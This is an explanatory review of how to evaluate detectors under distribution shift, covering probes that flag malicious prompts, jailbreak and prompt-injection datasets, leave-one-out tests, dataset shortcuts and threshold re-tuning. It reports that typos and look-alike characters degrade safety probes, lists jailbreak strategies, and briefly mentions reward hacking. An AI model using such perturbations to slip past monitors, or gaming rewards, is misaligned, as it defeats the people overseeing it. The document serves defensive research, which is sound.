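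Relative drops in AUROC need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues divide the AUROC after a transformation by the AUROC before it, but random scoring already has an AUROC of 0.5. GLTR starts at 0.845 in their experiments, so it would keep 59% of its AUROC even if its scores became random. A high relative score also means little if the detector was already useless at the required FPR before the transformation. One detector they trained kept 87% of its AUROC on average under their transformations, but its TPR at 5% FPR was only 5.4% on unaltered text, the lowest of the 12 detectors they tested.

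Some studies count changed decisions instead. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026), heavy alteration turned 25.4% of a classifier's correct predictions into wrong ones. Recall fell by 0.145, and F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, fell by 0.095. The 25.4% figure does not account for any wrong predictions that the alteration corrected.

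A paired test uses changes in both directions. Suppose a detector flags 800 of 1,000 target texts before a transformation and 780 afterwards. If the two counts came from separate samples of texts, this drop of 2 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points and could easily be chance. But if the same texts were used and the detector stopped flagging 30 of them and started flagging 10 others, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points. McNemar's test uses only those 40 texts. If the two kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time.

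With 110 losses and 90 gains, the drop would still be 2 points, but a split that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The detector's classifications would also have changed for about a fifth of the texts, which the net drop doesn't show. Like the margins in the previous section, the test treats the texts as independent, and its result applies only to the transformation the researcher used.

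### Typing errors and malicious prompts

A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input instead of text. Chatbot providers can use probes to check prompts while the model is processing them. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested whether ordinary typing errors disrupt probes that detect malicious prompts.

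The researchers collected 168,440 texts from 29 public datasets, about a third of them malicious. Their main probe is a linear classifier that uses one activation from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, taken in the last layer at the end of the user's message. They trained it on four fifths of the texts, tested it on the rest, and rotated the split until every text had been tested. The training texts were unaltered. The researchers then scored the texts again after a program had inserted typing errors and a misplaced capital and changed the closing punctuation, with an average of 3.3 edits per text.

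| Measure | Unaltered | Altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.993 | −0.0055 |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 99.5% | 96.7% | −2.8 points |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 97.4% | 85.4% | −12.0 points |

All three rows describe the same scores. The AUROC barely changed, but at 1% FPR the share of malicious prompts that the probe missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. This 12-point increase had a standard deviation of about half a point across the five test sets.

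David and colleagues chose a new threshold for the altered texts to hold the FPR at 1%, so the 85.4% already includes re-tuning. Further re-tuning couldn't recover this loss at that FPR, because the edits had lowered the scores of some malicious prompts below those of benign ones. Catching 97.4% of the altered malicious prompts would require an FPR above 5%. The result doesn't show how the classifier would perform at the old threshold, which would probably have given an FPR above 1% because some benign texts scored higher after the edits.

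The drop is evidence against the probe only if the altered prompts kept the same intent. To check this, David and colleagues took 100 prompts, half of them malicious, and collected answers to the original and altered versions from three language models. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether each pair of answers reflected the same understanding of the request. It judged the intent preserved in 94.6% of 594 pairs, which included a much harsher test with a typo in every second word. For ordinary typing errors alone, the results table implies 98.7% overall and 97.3% for malicious prompts.

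If the remaining 2.7% of malicious prompts really had lost their intent, and the same share applied to the main collection, mislabelling could explain at most about a quarter of the 12-point drop. The check is limited because it used 49 malicious prompts and relied on one model's judgement of other models' answers. On the harsher test, where the main probe dropped 6.9 points, the judge found that 8.2% of the malicious pairs didn't preserve the intent, so changed labels could in principle account for the entire drop.

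David and colleagues also investigated why so few edits do so much damage. A typo rotates the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees, but the effect falls below 15% of that within about ten tokens. The edits cluster near the end of the message, where the probe takes its input. A more complex classifier at the same position lost 12.5 points, so greater capacity didn't help. Probes that combined activations from the whole message lost at most 0.5 points.

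The harsher test, with typos spread throughout the message, reversed part of this ranking. A whole-message probe that averages over all tokens had the smallest loss of the five main probes under the clustered edits (0.3 points) but the largest under the spread-out ones (16.8 points). Two others, which give more weight to the most informative tokens, lost about four points.

### Training on some transformations and testing on others

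Developers often respond to such drops by adding altered texts to the training data. The operator needs to know whether this improves the detector only on the transformations used in training or on others too. The full design therefore trains several versions of a detector, each on different transformations, and tests every version on all of them.

| Training texts | Test: unaltered | Test: typos | Test: paraphrases | Test: look-alike characters |
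|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | baseline | unseen | unseen | unseen |
| Typos added | side effect | seen | unseen | unseen |
| Typos and paraphrases added | side effect | seen | seen | unseen |
| All three added | side effect | seen | seen | seen |

Reading down a column shows what training on that transformation adds. If the TPR on look-alike characters rises between the first row and the third, the detector has generalised from typos and paraphrases. The "side effect" column shows whether the additional training has made the detector worse on ordinary text. A similar table can describe calibration, with rows for the transformations in the calibration set. A study should report both, because a detector's threshold may have been chosen using texts altered by a transformation it never trained on.

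Many experiments fill in only part of the table. For example, *WaveDetect* (2026) tests a detector trained on RAID's base texts against 11 transformations. It describes the result as relatively good but "still insufficient" and recommends adding suitable texts to the training data.

#### A test on mostly familiar edits

David and colleagues retrained their main probe on altered texts. At a 1% false positive rate, the new probe detected 97.5% of the unaltered malicious prompts and 93.8% of the altered ones. Retraining reduced the gap from 12.0 points to 3.7 without lowering performance on unaltered text.

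The training edits largely matched the test edits. In training, a program applied a random selection from four groups of edits: a typo in the last word, an added or removed full stop, a misplaced capital and a changed closing mark. The test used a fixed combination of five edits, four of which came from the same groups. The fifth, a second typo earlier in the message, was absent from training but was a keyboard slip like the first. The experiment therefore mainly tests new combinations, and the remaining 3.7 points provide little evidence about unfamiliar transformations. Unfamiliarity isn't needed to explain them, since the TPR ranged from 93.8% to 98.0% when David and colleagues tested single edits from the training list.

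Moving the point where the probe takes its input worked better. David and colleagues appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, ran the model over it, and gave the probe the activation at its end, where the effect of a typo has mostly faded. They then discarded the added text, so it didn't affect the model's answer. The retrained probe caught 99.3% of unaltered and 98.7% of altered malicious prompts, a loss of 0.6 points. This is about a sixth of the loss that remained after training on altered texts, although they call the difference an order of magnitude.

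This probe never trained on altered texts, so all the edits were new to it. However, its design wasn't independent of the test, because David and colleagues chose it after finding that the effect of a typo fades with distance. The advantage also disappeared on datasets left out of training, where the edits lowered TPR by 4.5 points with the added text and 3.5 without it. The probe with the added text had started from a higher TPR there, 47.2% against 38.9%, so its TPR had more room to fall.

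#### Transformations that training never covered

Mady and colleagues came closer to the full table with a detector of machine-written text, which they trained on several datasets including RAID. They cleaned the training texts with a program that replaces look-alike characters with ordinary ones and removes invisible characters and surplus spaces. This turned many altered texts back into exact copies of their originals, so removing duplicates eliminated three of RAID's transformations from the training data. They trained a second version of the detector on the uncleaned texts, which still contained all three.

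The table gives the TPR at 1% FPR on RAID's hidden test set, with thresholds set separately for each domain.

| Training texts | Test texts | Unaltered | Look-alike characters | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned, so both unseen | As they are | 95.3% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| Uncleaned, so both seen | As they are | 97.2% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Uncleaned, so both seen | Cleaned | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

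Training on RAID's other transformations, such as misspellings, synonyms and paraphrases, didn't prepare the first version for strange characters. Cleaning and removing duplicates had also left it about 35% fewer RAID texts to train on, but a general shortage of data should have hurt it on the other transformations too, and the difference was confined to these two. Random variation between training runs can't explain the difference either. When Mady and colleagues repeated one configuration with three random seeds, the TPR at 1% FPR varied by 10.7 points, which casts doubt on small differences but not on gaps of more than 70 points.

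Extra spaces were the third transformation missing from the cleaned training data, but they caused no comparable drop. The damage a transformation does therefore depends on more than whether it is unseen. An extra space leaves the words recognisable to the language model, whereas a look-alike character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Cleaning the test texts solves the problem by restoring the originals, but only for changes the program can reverse. It made no difference on two datasets without look-alike characters.

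Adding more altered texts to the training data doesn't necessarily make a detector generalise better. When Mady and colleagues trained on all of RAID's training texts, with about six times as many altered examples, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate rose by 0.55 points on RAID and fell by 3.4 points on MAGE. The gain is well within the variation between seeds. The fall is larger than the uncertainty from sampling test texts, but each figure comes from a single training run.

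Salman and colleagues trained a spam classifier on messages altered in some ways and tested it on messages altered in ways they had held out from training. The classifier's robustness carried over almost completely to unseen edits of the same class as the training edits, but a substantial gap remained for edits that work differently, such as swapping in look-alike characters. They call the benefit of training on altered messages "class-bounded".

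RADAR may be an exception. It was trained against a paraphrasing program, yet look-alike characters reduced its TPR in *RAID* only from 70.9% to 59.3%, a loss of 11.6 points compared with 41.9 for Binoculars. *RAID* credits RADAR's training for this robustness. That may be right, but RADAR also differs from the other detectors in its underlying language model and training texts. A fair comparison would need a second RADAR trained in the same way on unaltered texts.

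Both controlled comparisons found large failures when look-alike characters were new to the detector, while Salman and colleagues found small gaps for close relatives of the training edits. A developer who trains on four kinds of typo and tests on a fifth will therefore probably get a good result, but learn little about how the classifier handles look-alike characters. A stricter test excludes from the training data every transformation that works in a similar way to the one being tested.

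## Experiments that leave out a whole dataset, domain or attack type

Text from a new source can differ from the training texts in topic, format, authorship and labelling at once. A list of transformations can't reproduce that combination, so researchers hold out each of their existing datasets in turn as the new source. Without paired texts, though, they can't attribute a drop in performance to a single cause.

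### The leave-one-out procedure

Suppose a developer has K labelled datasets for the same task. A leave-one-out test takes four steps:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a classifier on the other K−1 datasets, and settle everything else about it, including the threshold, without using the one set aside.
3. Score the texts in the set-aside dataset and record the error rates.
4. Return it to the pool and repeat with the next dataset until each has served once as the test.

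Leaving out each of the K datasets in turn gives K results, each from a different classifier. The developer will eventually use another classifier, trained on all K datasets, which may perform better on a new source because it was trained on one more dataset. Researchers can also leave out a topic or a type of attack.

The procedure comes from domain generalisation, a branch of machine learning in which researchers train a model on data from several domains and test it on a domain left out of training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) traces the problem to papers from 2011 and 2013. Domain generalisation is harder than the spam example of Ben-David and colleagues, in which the developer already had unlabelled mail from the new user.

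### Choosing a model without the left-out data

Besides the training data, a developer chooses the learning rate, the number of training steps and the layer from which a probe takes its input, all of which affect the result. Someone who tries 20 combinations and keeps the one that scores best on the left-out dataset has used that dataset's labels to choose the classifier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete until it specifies how to make these choices. They also want researchers to mark clearly any result for which they used the test domain to make these choices.

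They compared three selection rules on seven image collections, using nine training algorithms. For each algorithm and left-out domain, they trained 20 models with random settings and used each rule to pick one. They repeated the whole study three times. The accuracies below are for the simplest algorithm, which minimises the average error on all the training data.

| Rule | The chosen settings do best on | Assumption | Average accuracy |
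|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Unused examples from the training domains | The new domain resembles the old ones | 67.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Each training domain in turn, left out of training | All domains come from a common pool | 63.8% |
| Test-domain validation ("oracle") | Examples from the test domain | The researcher has labels from the test domain | 68.9% |

None of the other eight algorithms beat the simplest one by more than a point on average under any rule for choosing settings. But the rule made a large difference on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. Invariant risk minimisation scored 70.2% there with settings chosen on the test domain, 11.7 points above the simplest algorithm. With settings chosen on the training domains, it scored 51.8%, slightly below the simplest algorithm's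 52.0%. A researcher who tuned on the test domain would have reported a large gain that nobody could reproduce on a domain without labels.

Colored MNIST also accounts for most of the leave-one-domain-out rule's poor average. Without that dataset, the rule trails training-domain validation by 0.8 points instead of 3.2. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't claim that either rule is the right way to choose settings. *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) argues that the traditional rules may not suit domain generalization, and proposes considering both classification error and a measure of how much the domains differ.

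These experiments used images, but the argument about tuning doesn't depend on the kind of data. The leave-one-domain-out rule needs far more training runs than training-domain validation, because it runs a second leave-one-out test inside the first. With 17 datasets and 20 candidate settings, it needs about 5,500 runs, compared with 340.

### Malicious prompts from an unseen dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the leave-one-out procedure to detectors of malicious prompts, using 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions placed in material that an AI system reads during a task, such as an email. Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a closely related one, then left out each of the resulting 17 in turn.

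The main detector is a linear probe on activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taken at the end of the user's message. Its AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation with random splits, where every dataset supplies both training and test prompts, and 0.997 on the official test sets that came with six of the datasets. When the test dataset was left out of training, the AUROC fell to 0.912. The pattern was the same for three other language models.

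| Language model | Cross-validation | Dataset left out | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 points |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 points |

(The two AUROCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points, more than rounding can explain, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.)

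The 8.4-point gap means that the share of malicious–benign pairs the Llama probe ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The detector would be of limited use at a low FPR. With the threshold set for an FPR of 3% on left-out benign datasets, it caught between 54% and 88% of malicious prompts, depending on the attack category. At 0.4% FPR, it caught between 12% and 46%.

Fomin chose each model's layer and token position by leave-one-out accuracy, which is the oracle selection that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn about. On Llama, accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across the layers and positions tried, so this choice can matter a good deal. The bias for Llama should be small because the reported layer wasn't quite the best one. For the other three models, the left-out scores are probably somewhat too high, and the true gaps somewhat larger than reported.

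Six datasets have official test splits, which allow a comparison of accuracy dataset by dataset. The threshold is 0.5 throughout.

| Dataset | Contents | Own test split, dataset in training | Dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Mixed | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | Mixed | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
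| Deepset | Mixed | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | Mixed | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns come from different prompts, because the left-out test used the main collection instead of the official test splits. Each of the four large gaps is based on thousands of prompts, so sampling error can't explain them, but differences in the mix of prompts might explain part of them. Deepset's test split has only 116 prompts and a margin of error of about 7 points, so its true gap could be zero.

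Across all 17 datasets, left-out accuracy ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 99.6% on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. Accuracy also depended on the language model. On InjecAgent, where a tool returns the attacker's instruction, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

Fomin reports a pooled AUROC of 0.912, with a 95% confidence interval 0.4 points wide. The interval accounts only for uncertainty from sampling prompts. For a claim about a new dataset, the sample size is 17 datasets. If these were a random sample of possible sources, the average accuracy of 80.6% on left-out datasets would have a margin of error of about 8 points.

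### Signs that the probes recognise datasets

All the prompts in Mosscap share one system prompt, which tells the model to guard a secret password. A classifier trained on Mosscap can identify its 10,114 prompts from that text and label them all malicious without using what the user wrote. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only one class, so recognising that a prompt comes from one of them is enough to label it correctly.

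Fomin tested whether activations carry this information by training a second classifier to predict which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. Its accuracy was 89.1% on the activations that the main probe uses and 96.6% on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Random guessing would give 5.6%. The malicious-prompt detector could therefore use dataset identity as a shortcut, but these results don't show that it does, because any classifier based on the prompts' meaning could easily tell business emails from password attacks.

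A second measure looks at the detector itself. Each sparse-autoencoder feature j has a coefficient wⱼ in a linear detector trained on all datasets, and a coefficient wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ in the one trained without dataset i. The retention of the feature is the smallest ratio between them:

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

A feature with a retention near 1 matters about equally whichever dataset is left out. If retention is near zero, the feature's weight comes from one dataset, and if it is negative, the weight changes sign without that dataset. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, which applied to 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients on Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). The Llama figure falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with 0.7.

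Six of the 14 were active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so they would have passed a simpler check for attack detection. One of these six kept only 3% of its coefficient when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

However, low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Six of the shortcuts on Llama depended on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction attempts in the collection. A feature that correctly recognised such attempts would also lose its weight without Mosscap, because the remaining data would contain few of them.

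Fomin then tried seven ways of reducing the dependence on datasets. The table gives the change in left-out accuracy.

| Intervention | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Training the detector so that a second network can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
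| Weighting them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing the two classes | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features on Gemma to zero | +0.7 |

None of the seven methods comes close to closing the 8.4-point gap, although the comparison is loose because the gap is in AUROC and these changes are in accuracy. The tuning wasn't exhaustive, and Fomin doesn't rule out better settings. Removing the 16 directions that identify datasets is the most informative of the seven. It raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks in emails, and lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent, while removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The directions that identify datasets therefore seem to overlap with those that identify attacks, so deleting one kind of information damages the other.

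### Objections to the shortcut explanation

If shortcuts caused the gap, removing them should raise scores on the left-out datasets. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features on Llama, the average AUROC over the datasets with both classes went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features supplying the same information, and so doesn't claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. Redundancy is plausible with 131,072 features, but it makes the shortcut explanation hard to refute, because it could account for any removal that didn't raise the scores.

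Accuracy on a wholly malicious dataset is just the true positive rate, so a probe that flagged everything in that format would score 100%. InjecAgent contains no harmless conversations in which a tool returns a result, so we can't tell from the 98.9% on Llama whether the probe detects the attack or the format.

In reply, Fomin reports the gap on the mixed datasets alone, which is 12.5 points without BIPIA, a 95% malicious set of instructions embedded in documents, and 41.1 points with it. The 41.1 can't come from the main probe, because that probe's left-out accuracy was at least 63.1% on every mixed dataset, so no gap could exceed 36.9 points. The 12.5 may therefore also describe a different probe. The official test splits support the reply better, because two of the four mixed datasets have gaps of 18 and 25 points on those splits.

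An AUROC needs both classes, so it can't be computed for a single-class dataset, and Fomin computes one AUROC from all the left-out scores together. Pooling scores from 17 different probes can also lower the AUROC, even when each probe ranks its own left-out dataset perfectly. Suppose one probe gives the benign texts in its left-out dataset 0.1 and the malicious ones 0.4, and another gives 0.5 and 0.9. Each probe has an AUROC of 1 on its own. In the pool, malicious texts with 0.4 rank below benign texts with 0.5, and if the four groups are equally large, the AUROC is 0.75.

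Any two of Fomin's probes share 15 of their 16 training datasets, so their scales probably differ less than this. Pooling can also raise the overall figure, because it includes very easy benign datasets such as Dolly. Pooling does not affect the AUROC within each of the six mixed datasets, which ranged from 0.655 for BIPIA to 0.994 for SafeGuard. The probe tested on BIPIA therefore did rank its examples poorly, but the overall figure of 0.912 does not measure the performance of any one detector.

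The gap has at least two other possible explanations. First, without Mosscap, the probe has seen hardly any password extraction, so it may miss such prompts as it would any unfamiliar attack. Second, the datasets follow different labelling conventions. Some count a plainly worded harmful request as malicious, while others collect only attempts to override instructions. A probe that recognises the dataset can learn each convention separately, which raises its cross-validation score. No single rule could then label every dataset correctly, which is the situation Ben-David and colleagues describe with a large λ. Adding harmless texts in the format of each malicious dataset, and relabelling everything by one standard, would help to separate these causes.

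The leave-one-out result is therefore better supported than the explanation for it. Cross-validation overstated performance on unseen datasets for every model tested. Fomin adds that how much it overstates performance depends on the choice of datasets, and that the test measures ordinary distribution shift, not resistance to an attacker who adapts to the detector.

### Leaving out a type of attack

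A left-out dataset may still closely resemble others in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both contain harmful requests and produce similar activations. Fomin's probe detected 71.1% of these requests when one dataset was left out at a time, but only 44.6% when both were left out. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, leaving out the whole category instead of a single dataset changed accuracy by one point or less, so related datasets had helped much less with those attacks.

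Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, left out jailbreak strategies instead of datasets. They collected about 1,480 jailbreaks and 13,700 ordinary prompts and sorted the jailbreaks by strategy, such as asking a model to play a character. They then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts, leaving one strategy out of training each time. Five strategies had enough examples to test.

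| Left-out type | Related types still in training | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as a superior model | Two | 100% |
| Claiming administrator rights | Two | 100% |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | Two | 96% |
| Playing a character | Some, but the smallest training set | 96% |
| Appealing to ethics | None | 92% |

With all types in training, the average TPR was 98.3%, a miss rate of 1.7%. The miss rate for ethical appeals was 8%, nearly five times as high. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the near-perfect results to related types that remained in training, since the top three rows all belong to one family. They conclude that the more distinct a strategy is, the less likely it is to be detected.

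The pattern is plausible and agrees with the harmful-request result, but it is based on only five types, and the labelled set had only ten examples of ethical appeals. A direct test would leave out all three related types together and see whether the TPR falls.

The high scores also warrant some caution. Hawkins and colleagues labelled only some of the jailbreaks by hand and used classifiers with an accuracy of just over 80% to label the rest, so some prompts of a held-out type probably remained in the training data under another label. Nearly all the prompts also came from one collection, so the held-out strategies were written in a familiar style. The experiment therefore tests a change of strategy within one source, and scores could fall much further on a new source.

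### Copies and near-copies

A test on a left-out dataset is also too easy if the same texts appear in the datasets used for training. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them benign. Fomin says leaving out a dataset eliminates this leakage, but copies in the other datasets stay in the training data. The false positive rate on the left-out benign datasets may therefore look too low. Fomin expects removing the duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap.

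Near-copies are harder to find. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluate a commercial detector of malicious prompts on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. They cut each prompt into overlapping five-character strings and compare two prompts by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct strings found in both prompts divided by the number found in either. They group prompts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into the same group, even if A and C are less similar than that.

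A prompt of 500 characters has 496 such strings. Replacing one character changes up to five of them, so k scattered replacements leave 496 − 5k strings in common out of 496 + 5k. The ratio stays above 0.8 up to k = 11. The method therefore catches copies with about a dozen typos, but usually not a paraphrase.

Goehausen and Sousa then run five-fold cross-validation twice with the same detector design. In one run they assign prompts to the folds individually, and in the other they keep each group within one fold. Both runs preserve the class proportions so that the comparison doesn't mix leakage with changes in those proportions. The difference in F1 estimates how much the detector gains from training on near-copies of test prompts.

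Suppose 20% of the malicious test prompts have a near-copy in training, and the detector catches 99% of these but 85% of the rest. The ungrouped TPR is 87.8%. If prompts with copies are otherwise no easier to detect than the rest, the grouped TPR is 85%, and the 2.8-point difference comes from leakage.

Goehausen and Sousa explain this calculation but don't state its result for the real detector. Their headline F1 of 97.4% comes from the ungrouped run, so it may be partly due to leakage. As further evidence against leakage, they shuffled the true labels, compared the existing predictions with the shuffled labels, and found agreement at chance level. But a detector that had memorised every test prompt would also agree with shuffled labels only by chance, so this check can't detect leakage.

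Grouping near-copies doesn't remove dataset shortcuts, because examples from every benchmark still appear in both the training and test sets. Goehausen and Sousa therefore also leave out whole datasets, and report that the score on ILION-Bench was far below the average. They attribute this to its role-playing structure. Running all three tests (random folds, grouped folds and left-out datasets) on one deduplicated collection would be more informative than running any two. The change in score from random to grouped folds would measure the effect of near-copies, and the change from grouped folds to left-out datasets would measure the effect of the source.

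Benchmark designers who know where each prompt came from can avoid the limits of text similarity. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, keeps each original prompt in the same part of the data as all its paraphrases and disguised versions. *RH-Detect* (2026) covers reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in its task. Some of its sources pair the same prompt with both an honest and a hacking answer, so it keeps identical prompts on the same side of the split. It also rotates which sources are left out of training.

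### Choosing a shift that is hard enough

A researcher learns little from testing on a left-out dataset that resembles the training data. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that many earlier studies chose their test datasets by popularity, and often trained on one set of film reviews and tested on another. They propose that the training dataset should be large and varied, that the test datasets should come from different sources and differ in meaning, and that among the remaining candidates, those that cause the largest drop in performance should have priority. They used these rules to build BOSS, a benchmark with five tasks and 20 datasets.

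They trained a language model on Amazon reviews to classify text as positive, negative or neutral, then tested it on every candidate dataset. They measured how similar two datasets were in meaning by comparing their average numerical representations, with identical datasets scoring 100.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 100 | 90.9% |
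| DSC | Product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6% |
| DynaSent | Sentences written or chosen to be difficult | 57.3 | 47.4% |
| Yelp | Reviews of businesses | 49.2 | 89.3% |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7% |
| SST | Sentences from film reviews | 33.7 | 75.2% |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.7 | 49.9% |

Yuan and colleagues kept DynaSent, SST and SemEval as test sets. A researcher who tested only on IMDb would have concluded that the model handles new sources well. IMDb and DSC contain no neutral texts, which probably makes them easier. DynaSent resembles the Amazon reviews more than IMDb does but caused a much larger drop, so similarity was a poor guide to difficulty, and the only reliable way to find out whether a shift was hard was to test a model on it.

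The average drop on the chosen datasets overstates the drop on a typical new source, because the researchers picked them for their large drops. The average is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting performance on a new source. A dataset can also be hard because its labels are wrong or follow another convention. GPT-3.5 scored 74.5% on DynaSent and 68.3% on SemEval without any examples, so label problems can't fully explain accuracies near 50%. Yuan and colleagues caution that models like GPT-3.5 may have been trained on the test data.

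The hard datasets also made improvements difficult to find. Of five methods meant to increase robustness, only one helped on more than half of the datasets, much as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found with images. In one case, models that detected toxic comments more accurately in Civil Comments were less accurate on AdvCivil, which Yuan and colleagues made by automatically altering those comments to fool a classifier. Training-domain validation would therefore have picked the wrong model.

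Some later benchmarks for malicious prompts select test sets by the kind of failure they might expose. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), each dataset represents one shift. For example, BIPIA contains attacks embedded in documents, and NotInject contains harmless prompts with words typical of attacks. *PIDS-Bench* has separate sets for changes of domain, changes of structure, disguised attacks and difficult harmless prompts, and it weights the FPR and attack detection equally. It also provides a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, for every part of the data, so that anyone can detect changes made to the test sets after the results were known.

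## Experiments that re-tune the threshold after the shift

A detector may make many errors on a new source because it ranks the texts badly, or because it ranks them well but its threshold is in the wrong place. Re-tuning the threshold on the new texts can show which is the cause.

### Threshold loss and ranking loss

The table shows how three shifts affect the idealised detector. Its scores have a mean of 3 for target texts and 0 for other texts, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The old threshold is 2.33.

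| Shift | AUROC | FPR, old threshold | TPR, old threshold | TPR, re-tuned to 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| Both means rise by 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% | 75% |
| Target mean falls to 1.5 | 0.856 | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Target mean falls to 2.5, other mean rises to 0.5 | 0.921 | 3.4% | 57% | 37% |

If both means rise by 1, the two classes overlap as much as before, so the AUROC stays at 0.983. The old threshold now wrongly flags nine times as many texts, although its TPR also rises. Raising the threshold to 3.33 restores the original rates. If only the target mean falls, the old threshold still gives an FPR of 1%, so re-tuning to that rate does not change it, and the detector still misses four in five target texts.

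The threshold loss is the gap between the realised FPR and the target FPR. The ranking loss is the fall in TPR when the FPR is the same before and after the shift. The last row of the table has both, and the threshold loss there makes the ranking loss look smaller than it is. The TPR falls by 18 points at the old threshold but by 38 points at an equal FPR.

Re-tuning the threshold can't reduce the ranking loss, because it only selects a different point on the ROC curve for the new texts, and that curve depends only on the order of the scores. The 12-point loss from typing errors in David and colleagues' experiment was a ranking loss.

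The threshold loss depends on how many benign texts score just below the threshold. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) derives a bound on the FPR of a detector of machine-written text, with a penalty that grows with the shift. The bound trades off the size of the shift against the share of texts near the threshold. In the example, 8.2% of benign texts originally score between 1.33 and the threshold of 2.33. If the shift raises every score by 1, those texts cross the threshold and the FPR rises from 1% to 9.2%. A developer can count the texts near the threshold in advance, but can't know how far a future shift will move them.

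### High AUROC with poor accuracy

*MAGE* (2023), which introduced the dataset of the same name, provides an early example of a large threshold loss. The researchers trained Longformer, a language model for long documents, on nine of the ten domains and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. They also left out each of seven families of generating models in turn. They reported average recall (also called balanced accuracy), the mean of the TPR and the share of human texts left unflagged.

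| Left out of training | Threshold | FPR | TPR | Average recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original | 17.2% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 0.99 |
| A domain | Original | 62.0% | 98.8% | 68.4% | 0.93 |
| A domain | Reset | 17.1% | 80.5% | 81.8% | 0.93 |
| A model family | Original | 16.7% | 89.9% | 86.6% | 0.95 |
| A model family | Reset | 13.9% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 0.95 |

On unseen domains, the detector wrongly flagged 62% of human texts, even though it usually ranked machine text above human text (AUROC 0.93). Resetting the threshold raised average recall from 68.4% to 81.8%.

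Resetting the threshold happened to return the FPR to almost exactly its value on familiar domains, so the two losses are easy to measure separately. The threshold loss is the rise in FPR from 17% to 62% before the reset. The ranking loss is the fall in TPR from 98.3% to 80.5% at an FPR of 17%. Leaving out a model family caused hardly any threshold loss, so the reset raised average recall by only one point in that case.

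The researchers reset the threshold using 0.1% of the training data from each test domain, which was only four texts for CMV, a Reddit debating forum. Four is 0.1% of CMV's human-written training texts but a much smaller share of all its training texts, so they may have used only human-written texts. They then averaged the thresholds of the ten classifiers and applied the average to every domain. Four texts provide little information about one domain, but ten such samples can show that the old threshold is too low in general. The 81.8% was therefore measured on domains that were not used to train the scoring function but were all used to set the threshold.

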